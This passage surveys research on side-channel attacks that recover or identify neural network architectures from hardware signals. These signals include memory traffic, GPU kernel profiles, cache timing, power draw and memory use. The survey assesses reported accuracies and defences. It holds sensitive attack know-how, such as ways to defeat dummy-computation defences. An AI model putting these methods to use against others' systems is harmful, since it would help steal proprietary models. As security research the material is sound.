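Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) applied constraints like these to an accelerator, a chip designed specifically for neural networks, and narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures. According to Weerasena and Mishra, the attacker controls the accelerator's input and observes its memory traffic and timing. The accelerator processes one layer at a time, so when it starts to read data it has just written, a new layer has begun.

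The number 24 is a product of choices: two versions of the first convolution, two of the second and third taken together, one of the fourth and six of the fifth. The two versions of the second and third layers fit the same traffic exactly:

| | AlexNet | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 256 filters, 5×5 | 64 filters, 10×10 |
| Pooling after it | 3×3 | None |
| Weights in second layer | 614,400 | 614,400 |
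| Values written | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Third layer | 384 filters, 3×3 | 384 filters, 6×6 |
| Weights in third layer | 884,736 | 884,736 |
| Values written | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 |

Doubling a filter's width and height quadruples its weights, and using a quarter as many filters cancels the increase. Without pooling, the output is twice as wide and twice as high but has a quarter of the channels, so its volume is also unchanged. Execution time does little to distinguish the alternatives from the real layers, because the alternative second layer needs only 7% fewer multiplications than the real one, and the two versions of the third layer need exactly the same number.

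This ambiguity depends on the hardware. The accelerator pools a layer's output before writing it to memory, so the observer never sees the larger intermediate result. On a GPU, pooling often runs as its own kernel, so an observer would be able to tell whether a layer was pooled.

Hua, Zhang and Suh trained all 24 candidates and found top-1 accuracies between 46.5% and 58.8%. In their chart, the real AlexNet reached 57.3%, and three of the alternatives scored higher. An attacker who only wanted a good classifier could train the candidates and keep the best one, but this would not reveal which one the victim was using.

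For SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier built from eight similar modules, the traffic left so many possible structures that testing them all would have taken too much computation. The researchers reduced the list to nine by assuming that all the modules had the same structure. They also found that three passes through the training data, instead of the usual 70 or so, were enough to separate promising candidates from poor ones. Like the AlexNet result, this one dates from 2018 and concerns convolutional networks. Much of the answer can come from knowing how people design networks, but if a designer had varied the modules, the assumption would have removed the correct structure from the list.

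Weerasena and Mishra later narrowed the possibilities with measurements from inside the accelerator. In some accelerators, neighbouring processing units pass input values to each other, so the number of new values needed depends on the filter's width and how far it moves at each step. With these measurements, they reported fully recovering four convolutional networks, including AlexNet, although they still had to assume typical settings for the pooling layers.

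*Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes a similar attack on CPUs, in which the attacker uses the cache to learn how many matrix multiplications a network performs and the dimensions of the matrices. For VGG, a convolutional image classifier, this reduced the possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16 when the victim used the OpenBLAS library. The attack relies on tracking the victim's use of particular cache lines, which Naghibijouybari and colleagues had considered virtually impossible on a GPU.

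### Why a GPU is harder

In the four-layer example, each layer is one kernel and every value read or written appears in the memory traffic, but neither is true of GPUs in general.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that a single convolution could run as more than ten kernels. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has seven ways to compute a convolution and chooses among them at runtime. Some transform the data first to reduce the number of multiplications. A typical network launched between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and nothing in the traffic marked which kernels belonged to the same layer.

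As in the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the L2 cache can also hide some reads. cuDNN's temporary workspace adds other reads to the traffic that aren't part of the architecture. In the example, the observer subtracted 3,072 from 4,800 to get the number of weights. On a GPU, caching and workspace could make this subtraction meaningless.

Hu and colleagues therefore reversed the order of earlier attacks, which had calculated dimensions first and inferred the layer types from them. Their method, published in 2020 as *DeepSniffer*, identifies the layer types first, then the connections, and estimates dimensions last.

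### From kernels to layer labels

DeepSniffer starts with how long each kernel ran, how much data it read and wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. It counts the amount written by the previous kernel as the input, so that weights are not included. In the four-layer example, the ratio is 1 for ReLU, 4 for pooling and about 1,638 for the fully connected layer. If the attacker can see memory addresses, he also records how far back in the sequence a kernel's inputs came from.

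Hu and colleagues found that a classifier using only these numbers, one kernel at a time, mislabelled about 30% of kernels, and more than 50% in deeper networks. Normalisation, ReLU and some of the kernels in a convolution were too similar to tell apart reliably.

Researchers improved the results by borrowing a method from speech recognition. A speech recogniser often can't identify a sound in isolation, but it can narrow the options because only some sequences of sounds form words. Layers follow patterns too. For example, a fully connected layer seldom comes straight after a convolution, because two linear operations in a row do little that one couldn't.

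The method first uses an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information along a sequence, to estimate how likely each kernel is to belong to each of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, and two that join the outputs of separate branches, addition and concatenation. A decoder then searches for the most probable list of layers as a whole and merges kernels that belong to the same layer, so the attacker does not need to find the boundaries between layers first.

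The training data are an important advance over the 2018 experiment. Instead of running the victim's own program, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, recorded their kernels, and trained a model on the recordings, which they tested on well-known networks such as VGG and ResNet. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's network or a list of candidate networks, but does need a similar GPU and similar software, since the model learns how that particular combination turns layers into kernels.

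However, the random networks had some similarities to the test networks. The researchers built the random networks from blocks such as convolution followed by ReLU, with or without normalisation, and added shortcuts and branches. ResNet and VGG consist of much the same blocks. The researchers also fixed the size of the first layer's input and the last layer's output. A network with an unusual order of layers would be a harder test, because the context that corrects errors in conventional designs could cause errors there.

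### How accurate the lists were

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the layers that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted list into the correct one, and dividing by the length of the correct list. They reported these error rates for known networks:

| Network | Memory addresses available | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | No | 0.017 |
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
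| ResNet34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | Yes | 0.144 |

The networks in the first two rows are chains in which each layer feeds only the next. ResNets add shortcuts that skip some layers, and NASNet, designed by an automated search, has many branches.

Even an error rate below 0.07 means many mistakes in networks this long. ResNet152 has about 514 layers if normalisation, ReLU and addition are counted separately, as the researchers did, so its error rate corresponds to about 35 mistakes. An attacker who recognised the repeating blocks of a ResNet could probably correct many of these mistakes by hand. This would be harder with NASNet, where about one label in seven was wrong and the design is less regular.

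The accuracy came from using the kernels around each one as context. As the random networks became more complicated, the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.5 for the classifier that treated kernels separately, but only from 0.065 to 0.104 for the one that used the surrounding sequence.

The researchers also added random noise to the measurements. The average error rate was 0.08 with noise of up to 5% and 0.16 with noise of up to 30%. They concluded that the method was not sensitive to noise. The method did still work, but doubling the error rate is a substantial drawback for someone who wants to copy the network exactly.

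All these figures are from 2020 and cover convolutional networks on one GPU, an NVIDIA Tesla K40 running PyTorch. The seven layer types do not include attention, the characteristic operation of the transformers behind today's large language models. The researchers wrote that others could easily add new layer types and retrain the model, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Connections and dimensions

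If a network's layers form a simple chain, their order gives the connections between them. For a network with shortcuts or branches, DeepSniffer uses memory addresses to find the connections. If a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, it depends on that earlier layer. Weights and input images do not create false connections, because the GPU only reads them during inference.

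The attacker can trace connections between layers despite the caches because, by the time an addition layer combines two branches, the earlier branch's output has usually left the cache. Hu and colleagues found that more than 98% of an addition layer's reads went to main memory, as did more than half of a concatenation layer's. One overlapping address is enough to establish a connection, even if the attacker misses much of the traffic. Software that reuses freed memory could still create false connections, unless the attacker considers only the latest write to each address.

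The dimensions come from the ReLU layers. Their reads also missed the cache more than 98% of the time, so the traffic of a ReLU kernel is almost exactly the size of its input. The layer before must have produced that many values, and the layer after must accept them. The researchers' estimates for ResNet18 can be checked against its published design:

| Estimated values | Actual values | Actual shape |
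|---|---|---|
| 803,008 | 802,816 | 112 × 112 × 64 |
| 200,968 | 200,704 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| 100,616 | 100,352 | 28 × 28 × 128 |
| 50,368 | 50,176 | 14 × 14 × 256 |
| 25,280 | 25,088 | 7 × 7 × 512 |

Every estimate is within 1% of the real figure. Each is too high by about 200 or 250 values, which is a larger percentage error in the later, smaller layers.

But these are total volumes, and different shapes can have the same volume. The second row could also be 28 × 28 × 256 or 112 × 112 × 16. To choose, Hu and colleagues assumed that images were square and that filters moved one step at a time, then tried filter widths of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The second assumption is wrong for ResNet18, whose first convolution moves two steps at a time. If the filters moved one step and padding preserved the width, the first row would be 224 × 224 × 16, with twice the real width and a quarter of the real number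 of channels.

The filter width is also uncertain, because padding can again compensate for a wider filter and leave the ReLU volumes unchanged. In the four-layer example, the weight traffic revealed the width, but that traffic is unreliable on a GPU.

The researchers picked four sets of dimensions at random that met their constraints, all different from those of the real ResNet18, and did not claim to recover the exact ones. They considered this good enough because networks built this way helped them construct images that fooled the victim. The published error rates therefore describe only the order and types of the layers, so a correctly labeled list would have an error rate of zero even if every width were wrong.

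### A bus attack without a bus

Hu and colleagues considered an attacker who owns or can open a device that contains the network, such as a self-driving car. The attacker attaches probes to the connection between the GPU and its memory and to the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU. PCIe messages show when each kernel starts and ends, and traffic on the memory connection shows which addresses the kernel reads and writes. Encrypting the data wouldn't prevent the attack, since it doesn't use the values. After extracting the architecture from one device, the attacker could use it against every other device with the same network.

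They also described a weaker attacker, who estimates memory volumes from electromagnetic emissions and measures kernel times from those emissions or with a spy program on the GPU. This attacker does not learn any memory addresses, so he can reconstruct only simple chains of layers.

The researchers emulated the probe by reading kernel times and memory volumes from the GPU's performance counters, without using a real probe or measuring electromagnetic emissions. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for a physical attack, because the counters give totals for each kernel, while an attacker with a probe would have to calculate them from a stream of addresses. Data from electromagnetic emissions would be even noisier.

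The substitution gives more direct evidence of what counters reveal, because it shows that durations and memory volumes for the victim's own kernels are enough to recover most of the layer list. A machine's administrator can collect both. NVIDIA's 2019 restriction normally limits an ordinary user who profiles a packaged network to the durations, but it has no effect on someone with a probe.

Counters do not record addresses, however, so a user with counters alone, like the weaker attacker, can recover the order of the layers but not which of them a shortcut connects. For a ResNet, the user could often guess the connections, because an addition layer at the end of each block normally combines the block's output with its input.

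### Spying between the victim's turns

A spy program on a shared GPU can read only its own counters, but Naghibijouybari and colleagues had found that these carry a signal about the victim even when the two programs take turns. Wei and colleagues used this signal in 2020. According to Weerasena and Mishra, Wei's team recovered architectures from the GPU's switching between programs and attacked networks during training because training uses the same layers repeatedly.

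Turn-taking is also the more realistic setting for a shared server. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, consider MPS, the service in the main 2018 experiment, unsuitable for machines that several customers share. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, physical measurements are the main threat to edge devices such as Hu's car, while attacks through shared hardware are popular against clouds.

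After each of the victim's turns, the spy's counters record extra cache misses because the victim has displaced some of the spy's data from the cache. Layers that handle more data usually cause more misses. But the spy gets only one reading per turn, and several of the victim's layers may have run during that turn, so many layers would be hard to tell apart from a single pass through the network.

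Training helps the spy because it is repetitive. In each iteration, the network processes a batch of examples from the first layer to the last, and back-propagation then adjusts the weights in a backward pass. Batches are normally the same size, so the iterations closely resemble one another. A spy can look for the interval at which its readings repeat, use it to divide the trace into iterations, and overlay them. The switches fall at slightly different points in each iteration, so hundreds of iterations can cover the sequence more finely than one.

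Averaging over iterations also reduces random noise by the square root of their number, so 400 iterations cut it to a twentieth of the noise in one reading. Averaging does not remove errors that occur in every iteration, such as those caused by two short layers always running within the same turn. Dividing an iteration into layers is therefore harder than finding the iterations. The backward pass provides a check, since it goes through the layers in reverse order.

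Wei's attack is a greater threat to a company that trains its networks on shared machines than to one that only runs finished networks there, because inference requests arrive irregularly, their batches may vary in size, and there is no backward pass. But the spy still needs access to its own performance counters, which NVIDIA had restricted a year before the attack.

### When several layers become one kernel

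Hu and colleagues discussed several defences against DeepSniffer. Oblivious RAM disguises which addresses a program uses, but it can increase memory traffic tenfold, which they considered impractical for a GPU. Adding fake reads and writes would add less overhead, but their noise test suggested it would do little to hide the layer types. They also suggested compiling the network with TVM, which rearranges it to run faster.

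TVM makes the attack harder mainly through fusion, in which the compiler combines several layers into one kernel. In the four-layer example, the convolution writes 65,536 values to memory, and ReLU then reads them, replaces the negative ones with zero and writes them all back. A fused kernel applies ReLU before it writes anything. This removes 131,072 of the example's 463,562 transfers, or 28%, so developers have good reason to use fusion even if they aren't concerned about security.

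After fusion, the observer sees three kernels:

| Kernel | Values read | Values written |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | 4,800 | 65,536 |
| Pooling | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Fully connected | 180,224 | 10 |

The first row is identical to the one for a convolution without ReLU. An observer would probably guess that a ReLU is present, because most convolutions have one, but the volumes contain no evidence of it. DeepSniffer would lose its dimension estimates as well as the ReLU label, because it estimates dimensions from the traffic of ReLU kernels and there are none left.

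If a compiler also fused the pooling layer, the first kernel would read 4,800 values and write 16,384. A single convolution with 64 filters of width 3 and stride 2 would read and write the same number of values. Only timing could distinguish the two, because the fused version performs four times as many multiplications. The same ambiguity arose with AlexNet's second layer, because the accelerator pooled each layer's output before writing it.

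The compiler still follows rules when it fuses operations, so networks with similar layers produce similar fused kernels, and an attacker with the same compiler can learn the patterns. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, after confirming that earlier attacks failed on networks that TVM had fused. In their attack, a neural network first learns fusion patterns from GPU traces and predicts which operations the kernels contain. A second model then reconstructs the list of layers from the order of those operations.

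Sun and colleagues reported that their method outperformed the best earlier ones and was the first to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM in DeepSniffer, process a sequence one element at a time. They obtained this result before 2025, on networks optimised with the TVM compiler. The attacker has to know or guess which compiler the victim used, because another compiler may combine the same layers differently.

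## 2022–2026: Naming a model from run summaries and routine monitoring data

Hu and colleagues tried to rebuild an unknown network, and its dimensions stayed uncertain even when they had nearly the right list of layers. But many developers download a published network, such as ResNet-50, replace its last layer and train it further on their own data. An observer who suspects this can try to identify the published network, which is easier than rebuilding an unknown one. If the identification is correct, the observer can look up every filter size and connection, including those that memory traffic doesn't reveal.

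*EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) compares reconstructing an architecture with predicting it from a list of candidates. Reconstruction works on networks nobody has seen before, but it can identify only known layer types and has difficulty with irregular designs. Prediction gives either the exact architecture or the wrong one, and it fails if the victim's network isn't on the list.

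Identifying a network from a known set also takes much less information than reconstructing it. Choosing among 60 networks takes just under six bits, while specifying the width of a single layer takes nine if the width can be any multiple of 64 up to 32,768. Measurements too coarse to reconstruct a network can therefore still be good enough to identify it.

### A profile without order

O'Brien Weiss and two colleagues posted their attack, EZClone, in April 2023, with tests on 36 image classifiers. All three also co-wrote InferNet, the 2026 version, which extends the list to 90 networks in 21 families (groups of networks with a common design, such as the ResNets). Anwar and colleagues counted 24 of the networks twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow, so there are 66 different designs.

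The attacker first runs every candidate network and collects nvprof's aggregate profile of each, which omits the order of the kernels. The attacker then trains a classifier on these profiles, runs the victim's program, and gives its profile to the classifier. Anwar and colleagues collected 20 profiles per network on each of two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, for a total of 3,600. Each profile covered ten runs of the trained network, each on one all-zero input.

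The loss of order matters less than one might expect, because the call counts reveal how many layers of each kind a network has. The 2023 paper includes part of a GoogLeNet profile from the Quadro card. PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet has 57 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. Of these, 37 use 1×1 filters, 19 use 3×3 filters and one uses a 7×7 filter. The profile matches this design exactly:

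| Kernel | Calls in ten runs | Calls per run | Matching layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 570 | 57 | All 57 normalisations |
| Implicit convolution | 370 | 37 | The 1×1 convolutions |
| Winograd convolution | 190 | 19 | The 3×3 convolutions |

Winograd convolution saves multiplications when filters are small but larger than 1×1, which would explain why the library used it for the 3×3 layers. Somebody with GoogLeNet's published design could recognise the network from these three counts without a classifier.

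On the T4, RoBERTa spent 45% of its GPU time in two matrix multiplication kernels and another 50% copying data to the GPU, while GoogLeNet spent 32% of its time in the Winograd kernel. The kernel names therefore distinguish the language model from the image classifier, and the kernel counts can distinguish sizes within a family. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 12 blocks instead of 24, so its counts would be half as high if the library used the same kernels.

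A network's profile depends partly on the software and the GPU. Implicit convolution took the largest share of GoogLeNet's GPU time, 44%, in the 2023 profile from the Quadro, but Winograd took the largest share in the 2026 profile from the T4. The PyTorch versions also differed, so the GPU may not be the only cause. InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, spent 39% of its time in a kernel based on Fourier transforms, which helped to distinguish the two networks. But the transform is one of several ways to compute a convolution, and another version of the library might have used a different one.

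### What the 100% measures

The main test covered the 60 PyTorch networks, of which 56 were image classifiers and four were language models. Anwar and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. These are the test results for three of them:

| Measurements used | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
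| All | 100% | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| GPU kernels and memory copies | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Calls to NVIDIA's software | 100% | 83.4% | 66.4% |
| Mainly clock speed, temperature and power | 61.3% | 31.5% | 47.3% |
| Only whether each item appeared | 52.4% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

The test profiles came from the same programs on the same machine as the training profiles. A network launches the same kernels each time it processes the same input, and their durations vary little. Five of the seven classifiers did as well with one training profile per network as with 20. The 100% accuracy therefore shows that 60 networks have distinct, repeatable profiles. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers could identify a network in a program that another developer built with different software versions.

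Anwar and colleagues claim 100% accuracy over all 90 networks, but it isn't clear that any of their reported results cover the six TensorFlow language models, which include GPT-2 and Gemma. They got 100% from a random forest after adding TensorFlow profiles to the training data, and they describe those profiles as coming from 24 image classifiers.

Four of the seven classifiers were close to 100% accurate with only three measurements. These were the total and average time of the 128×64 matrix multiplication kernel, and the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results. This is plausible because even four distinguishable levels per measurement would give 4³ = 64 combinations, more than the number of networks. The best three measurements in 2023 came from different kernels, for comparisons, normalisation and convolution. So hiding one revealing kernel would achieve little, because the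 attacker could use others.

### When the network or the machine changes

Anwar and colleagues then changed the victim's network or its surroundings, using the 25 most informative kernel measurements for the tests on modified networks and on a second GPU. Random forest had been the most accurate classifier so far, but naive Bayes coped better with a new environment:

| Difference between training and test | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
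|---|---|---|
| New last layer, 10 classes instead of 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| New last layer, and half the weights pruned | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on Quadro, tested on T4 | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Trained on T4, tested on Quadro | 45.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Trained on TensorFlow, tested on PyTorch | 41.1% | 64.1% |

The first row is good evidence for the attack, because developers often adapt a network this way. But the change is small, affecting only one of the 58 layers in GoogLeNet that multiply by weights. Even so, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to 58.7% when it used all 450 kernel measurements, probably because some of them depended on the last layer. A developer who changed the widths of the middle layers would create a network that isn't on the list.

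The pruning result is limited because the test didn't cover software that skips operations on pruned weights. PyTorch doesn't skip them, so O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had expected pruning to make little difference.

The paper's headline accuracy of 75% across GPUs comes from the best of seven classifiers in the better of two transfer directions. An attacker who chose a classifier by its results on their own GPU would have picked the random forest, which was right less than half the time on the other card. Both cards belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, and the researchers tested no other generation. Naive Bayes still identified the right architecture family in more than 96% of cases.

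TensorFlow and PyTorch use largely different kernels, which explains the poor results across frameworks. Training the classifier on both frameworks solved the problem in the experiment, because the training data then included examples from the victim's framework. Differences between GPUs also matter less in the scenario Anwar and colleagues describe, because the attacker runs the program himself and can use the same GPU he used to train the classifier.

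### What the attacker could learn from the file

An attacker who has the program as a file could also try to read the file. Anwar and colleagues mention disassemblers such as Ghidra and IDA Pro, but argue that these require access to the file system and skill in reverse engineering. In their own scenario, however, the attacker already has the executable. If the developer packed an ordinary PyTorch weights file into it without encryption, the attacker can read the names and dimensions of the layers. For compiled networks, *DnD* (2022) presents a decompiler that turns the binary code back into a high-level description.

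O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also described a stronger attack that works on some programs. If a program loads PyTorch as a separate library when it starts, the attacker can substitute a copy with PyTorch's own profiler switched on. The resulting trace contains the layers and their hyperparameters, which the researchers' software converts into PyTorch code. The software rebuilt all the PyTorch image classifiers they tried. This attack needs no list of candidate architectures, but the layer types must be known.

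The GPU profile remains useful when the file is encrypted, when PyTorch is built into the program, or when a user has permission to run the program but not to read it. The method is also easy, because profiling a network takes 45 to 120 seconds and the attacker doesn't have to understand the program.

Anwar and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary account and can use nvprof. They argue that not all cloud platforms enforce NVIDIA's restriction, but acknowledge that some machine-learning services don't allow this access. The 2023 paper calls the need for administrator rights nvprof's biggest drawback, but notes that people have those rights on their own computers.

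Restricted access to profiling data is probably a smaller obstacle than either paper suggests. InferNet's best measurements are kernel names, call counts and durations. These come from an activity trace, which NVIDIA has let ordinary users collect again since CUDA 10.2, so the attack doesn't need the performance counters that remain restricted. With the full trace, an ordinary user could also estimate layer widths, as in the earlier fully connected layer example, even for a network that isn't on any list of known models.

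Anwar and colleagues prefer the summary because averaging removes variation caused by scheduling, heat and power management. That is convenient for an attacker with the full trace, but the result matters more for defence. Earlier researchers had suggested blurring the timing of events or reordering the calculation, and O'Brien Weiss and colleagues point out that these defences may not stop an attack that ignores order.

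A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model is in a much weaker position. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) notes that such cloud services mostly disable nvprof. The requests also run inside the provider's program, so a trace of the customer's own programs would not contain the network's kernels.

### Hiding a profile

Anwar and colleagues list but don't test four countermeasures: extra computation, random scheduling, less precise profiling data and restricted access to profilers. Restricting access does little against a user who controls the machine.

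Random scheduling seems a poor defense against this attack because a delay between two kernels doesn't change how long either one runs or how often the program calls it. Reporting less precise data would help more, but the attacker can compensate by running the program longer. For example, VGG-16 has 13 convolutions and VGG-19 has 16, so after 1,000 runs their totals differ by 3,000 calls, which rounding to the nearest hundred would not hide.

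Extra computation can change the counts themselves. In his thesis, *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (2023), O'Brien Weiss found that carefully inserted dummy computation reduced the attack's success rate. Anwar and colleagues recommend varying the dummy computation between runs so that an attacker can't subtract it. But dummy kernels can only add to a count. If the program adds between zero and five fake convolutions to each run, the smallest count over many runs will be the true one. Adding a fixed number of fake layers to every run would avoid this, but it would slow every run by the same amount, and an attacker who learned the number could subtract it.

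### Memory and processor load

Some attackers don't need a profile. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) uses readings that any user of an NVIDIA Jetson can collect. Jetsons are small computers for running neural networks in devices such as robots and cameras. A preinstalled tool reports the memory in use and the load on the GPU and each CPU core. The attacker needs a remote login or a malicious app on the victim's device, and a device of the same type to train a classifier on.

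The researchers used 20 image classifiers from eight families. They identified the family with 99% accuracy for the 12 networks in their training data. The other eight networks were variants left out of training, such as ResNet-34 when the training data included ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For these, they assigned 87.2% of traces to the right family. Anwar and colleagues list the result as 99% with 20 candidates, which makes the task look closer to their own, naming the exact network, than it was.

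Memory use was the most informative reading, giving 98% to 99% by itself, compared with 94.2% for GPU load and 89.2% for CPU load. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share one memory, so the system's ordinary memory reading also shows what the network allocates on the GPU. The researchers rescaled each trace to run from 0 to 1, so the classifier learned the shape of the curve rather than the number of megabytes.

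Each test program loaded its data and network, classified an image and ended. The attack's classifier used the middle eight seconds of each run, so much of the signal may have come from loading, which the paper doesn't separate from classifying the image. An app that loads its network once and then runs for weeks would show the loading pattern only at the start, so an attacker who arrived later would miss it.

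The researchers also assumed that nothing else was running. They tested this by encrypting and decrypting data in the background, and separately by adapting the networks to ten classes and smaller images:

| Conditions | Networks in the training data | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else running | 99% | 87.2% |
| Encryption of 10 MB in the background | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Encryption of 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
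| Encryption of 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Adapted networks, nothing else running | 71.7% | 82.4% |

Random guessing among eight families would be right 12.5% of the time, so the heaviest background load removed most of the signal. The researchers considered such a load unlikely because it would also slow the victim's network. But just 10 MB, on a device with 4 GB of memory, was enough to cut accuracy on unseen variants by more than 17 points. The memory reading covers the whole device, whereas InferNet's kernel measurements cover only one program.

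Patwari and colleagues also tested whether knowing a network's family helps an attacker fool it. They altered images to mislead a set of substitute networks, then gave the images to a DenseNet-121. Its accuracy fell from about 83% to 51% when the substitutes were VGG networks and to 28% when they were DenseNets. However, the DenseNet substitutes included DenseNet-121 itself, which gave the attacker more information than the family name alone would.

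### Power draw

In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) used only the power draw of a GeForce RTX 2060 in a Windows desktop. In their scenario, a customer buys a program, installs it and feeds it images while a free monitoring tool records the card's power sensors. The tool took 100 readings a second, which is too slow to follow individual layers in most of these networks but fast enough to capture the average power and how much it fluctuates.

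A random forest told ten image classifiers apart with 82.8% accuracy on a varied set of images and 73.6% on pictures of cats and dogs. Random guessing would give 10%. With 32 networks, many of them closely related, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

These figures may partly reflect the conditions of each recording. The researchers restarted the monitoring tool after each network, which suggests that all readings for one network and image set came from a single session. They then used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. A warm chip draws more power than a cool one, so a classifier could have learned the state of the card during each session as well as the network.

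Other results make this a reasonable concern. Patwari and colleagues left temperature out of their attack because heat from one program carries over to the next. When Anwar and colleagues used mainly clock speed, temperature and power, their random forest correctly classified 100% of its training data but only 61.3% of new profiles.

### When the network is not on the list

All of these classifiers perform closed-set identification, so they return a name from the list even when the victim's network isn't on it. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that this is a mild limitation, since companies have good reason to use the best published networks. That is plausible for a company that adapts a standard image classifier, but less so for one that has designed its own network. A company with its own design also has more to lose, because its architecture isn't already public like those on the attacker's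 list.

Suppose an attacker profiles 100 programs, 70 containing a network on his list and 30 containing a custom design. If his classifier correctly identifies every listed network, it would score 100% on a test like those above. On these programs it would score 70%, because it would wrongly give each custom network a name from his list.

Individual names can be even less reliable. If 10 of the 70 listed networks are ResNet-50, and 15 of the custom networks resemble ResNet-50 more than anything else on the list, the classifier will label 25 networks "ResNet-50" and be right about 10 of them, or 40%. Adding published networks to the list doesn't fix this unless they include the custom ones.

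The attacker could ignore the classifier's low-confidence answers. If this removed the answers for 24 of the 30 custom networks and 7 of the 70 listed ones, he would keep 69 answers, of which 63, or 91%, would be right. But to choose a sensible confidence threshold, he needs examples of unlisted networks that resemble the custom designs he will meet.

Arefin and Serwadda measured a milder version of the problem. They trained a classifier on one network from each of seven families, then used it to sort 32 variants into those families. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The published list of variants includes the seven training networks, so accuracy on unfamiliar ones may be lower. Every variant also belonged to one of the seven families, and the classifier would have no correct answer available for a network from an eighth.

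An attacker with a kernel profile can check the classifier's answer. If the answer is GoogLeNet, he can run GoogLeNet on the same GPU with the same software and compare the call counts. A program that makes 61 normalisation calls per run isn't an unmodified GoogLeNet. Power and memory readings vary too much from run to run for such an exact comparison, so an attacker who has only those must rely much more on his list of candidate models being complete.

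## 2019–2026: The same inference without performance counters

After NVIDIA restricted access to performance counters in 2019, programs could still time their own work on a GPU. Between 2019 and 2026, several groups tested how much an attacker could learn about a neural network from these timings alone.

### A probe in another virtual machine

Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Liu, Wei and colleagues studied this arrangement in their 2019 paper, *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, because it ruled out the earlier attacks. Each virtual machine had its own GPU memory and driver software, and none could read the hardware counters.

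Their spy repeatedly launched a small kernel that read a number from a random place in memory, squared it and wrote it back. The kernel took longer when the other virtual machine was using the GPU, so its running time was a crude substitute for a performance counter.

The victim classified images with one of five networks: AlexNet, VGG-16 and three versions of GoogLeNet. The researchers recorded 1,000 series of 1,000 timings for each network and trained four classifiers on 80% of the series. Random forest and nearest neighbours identified the network correctly in every test. Naive Bayes had an F1 score of 90%, and AdaBoost had 50%.

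The perfect scores come from an easy test, with only five candidate networks and an Intel HD 530, a small GPU built into a desktop processor. A large classifier keeps such a chip busy for a long time, so the slowdown is easy to measure. Telling the three GoogLeNets apart is more impressive than the perfect scores themselves.

The cause of the delays the probe measured is also unclear. Liu and colleagues attributed them to contention for memory and arithmetic units, but they also wrote that Intel's virtualisation gives the whole GPU to each virtual machine in turn. Some of the delay may therefore have been time the probe spent waiting for the victim's turn to end. The spy can use either kind of delay, but the difference matters to a defender because dividing up the cache would reduce contention but not waiting.

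### Timing the cache of a different GPU

Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spy in the GPU-box* that giving each user of a server a separate GPU does not always protect them from a spy. They used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink.

A program on one of these GPUs can reserve memory on a neighbouring GPU and read it over the link. The researchers found that this data passes through the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory, not the one that reads it. A spy program can therefore fill part of the neighbouring GPU's L2 cache with its own data without running anything on that GPU.

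The P100's 4 MB L2 cache has 2,048 sets, each holding 16 lines of 128 bytes, and each memory address maps to one set. The spy, which needs no performance counters or special privileges, fills a set with 16 lines of its own, waits, and times how long it takes to read them again. If the victim has used the set in the meantime, it has displaced some of the spy's data, and the reads take longer. In one test, a read took about 950 clock cycles if the other program had used the set, compared with about 630 otherwise.

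Naghibijouybari, a co-author, had argued in 2018 that attackers could hardly follow a GPU victim's use of the cache in such detail. Her objection still partly applies, because the attacker learns that something used a cache set but not which thread or layer, and a program's data can land in different sets each time it runs.

The test on a neural network was small. The victim was a PyTorch program that trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers tried four widths for that layer and monitored half the cache sets:

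| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average misses per run |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The widest layer has eight times as many neurons as the narrowest but caused only 1.8 times as many misses. Much of the traffic probably came from work that does not depend on the width, such as loading images.

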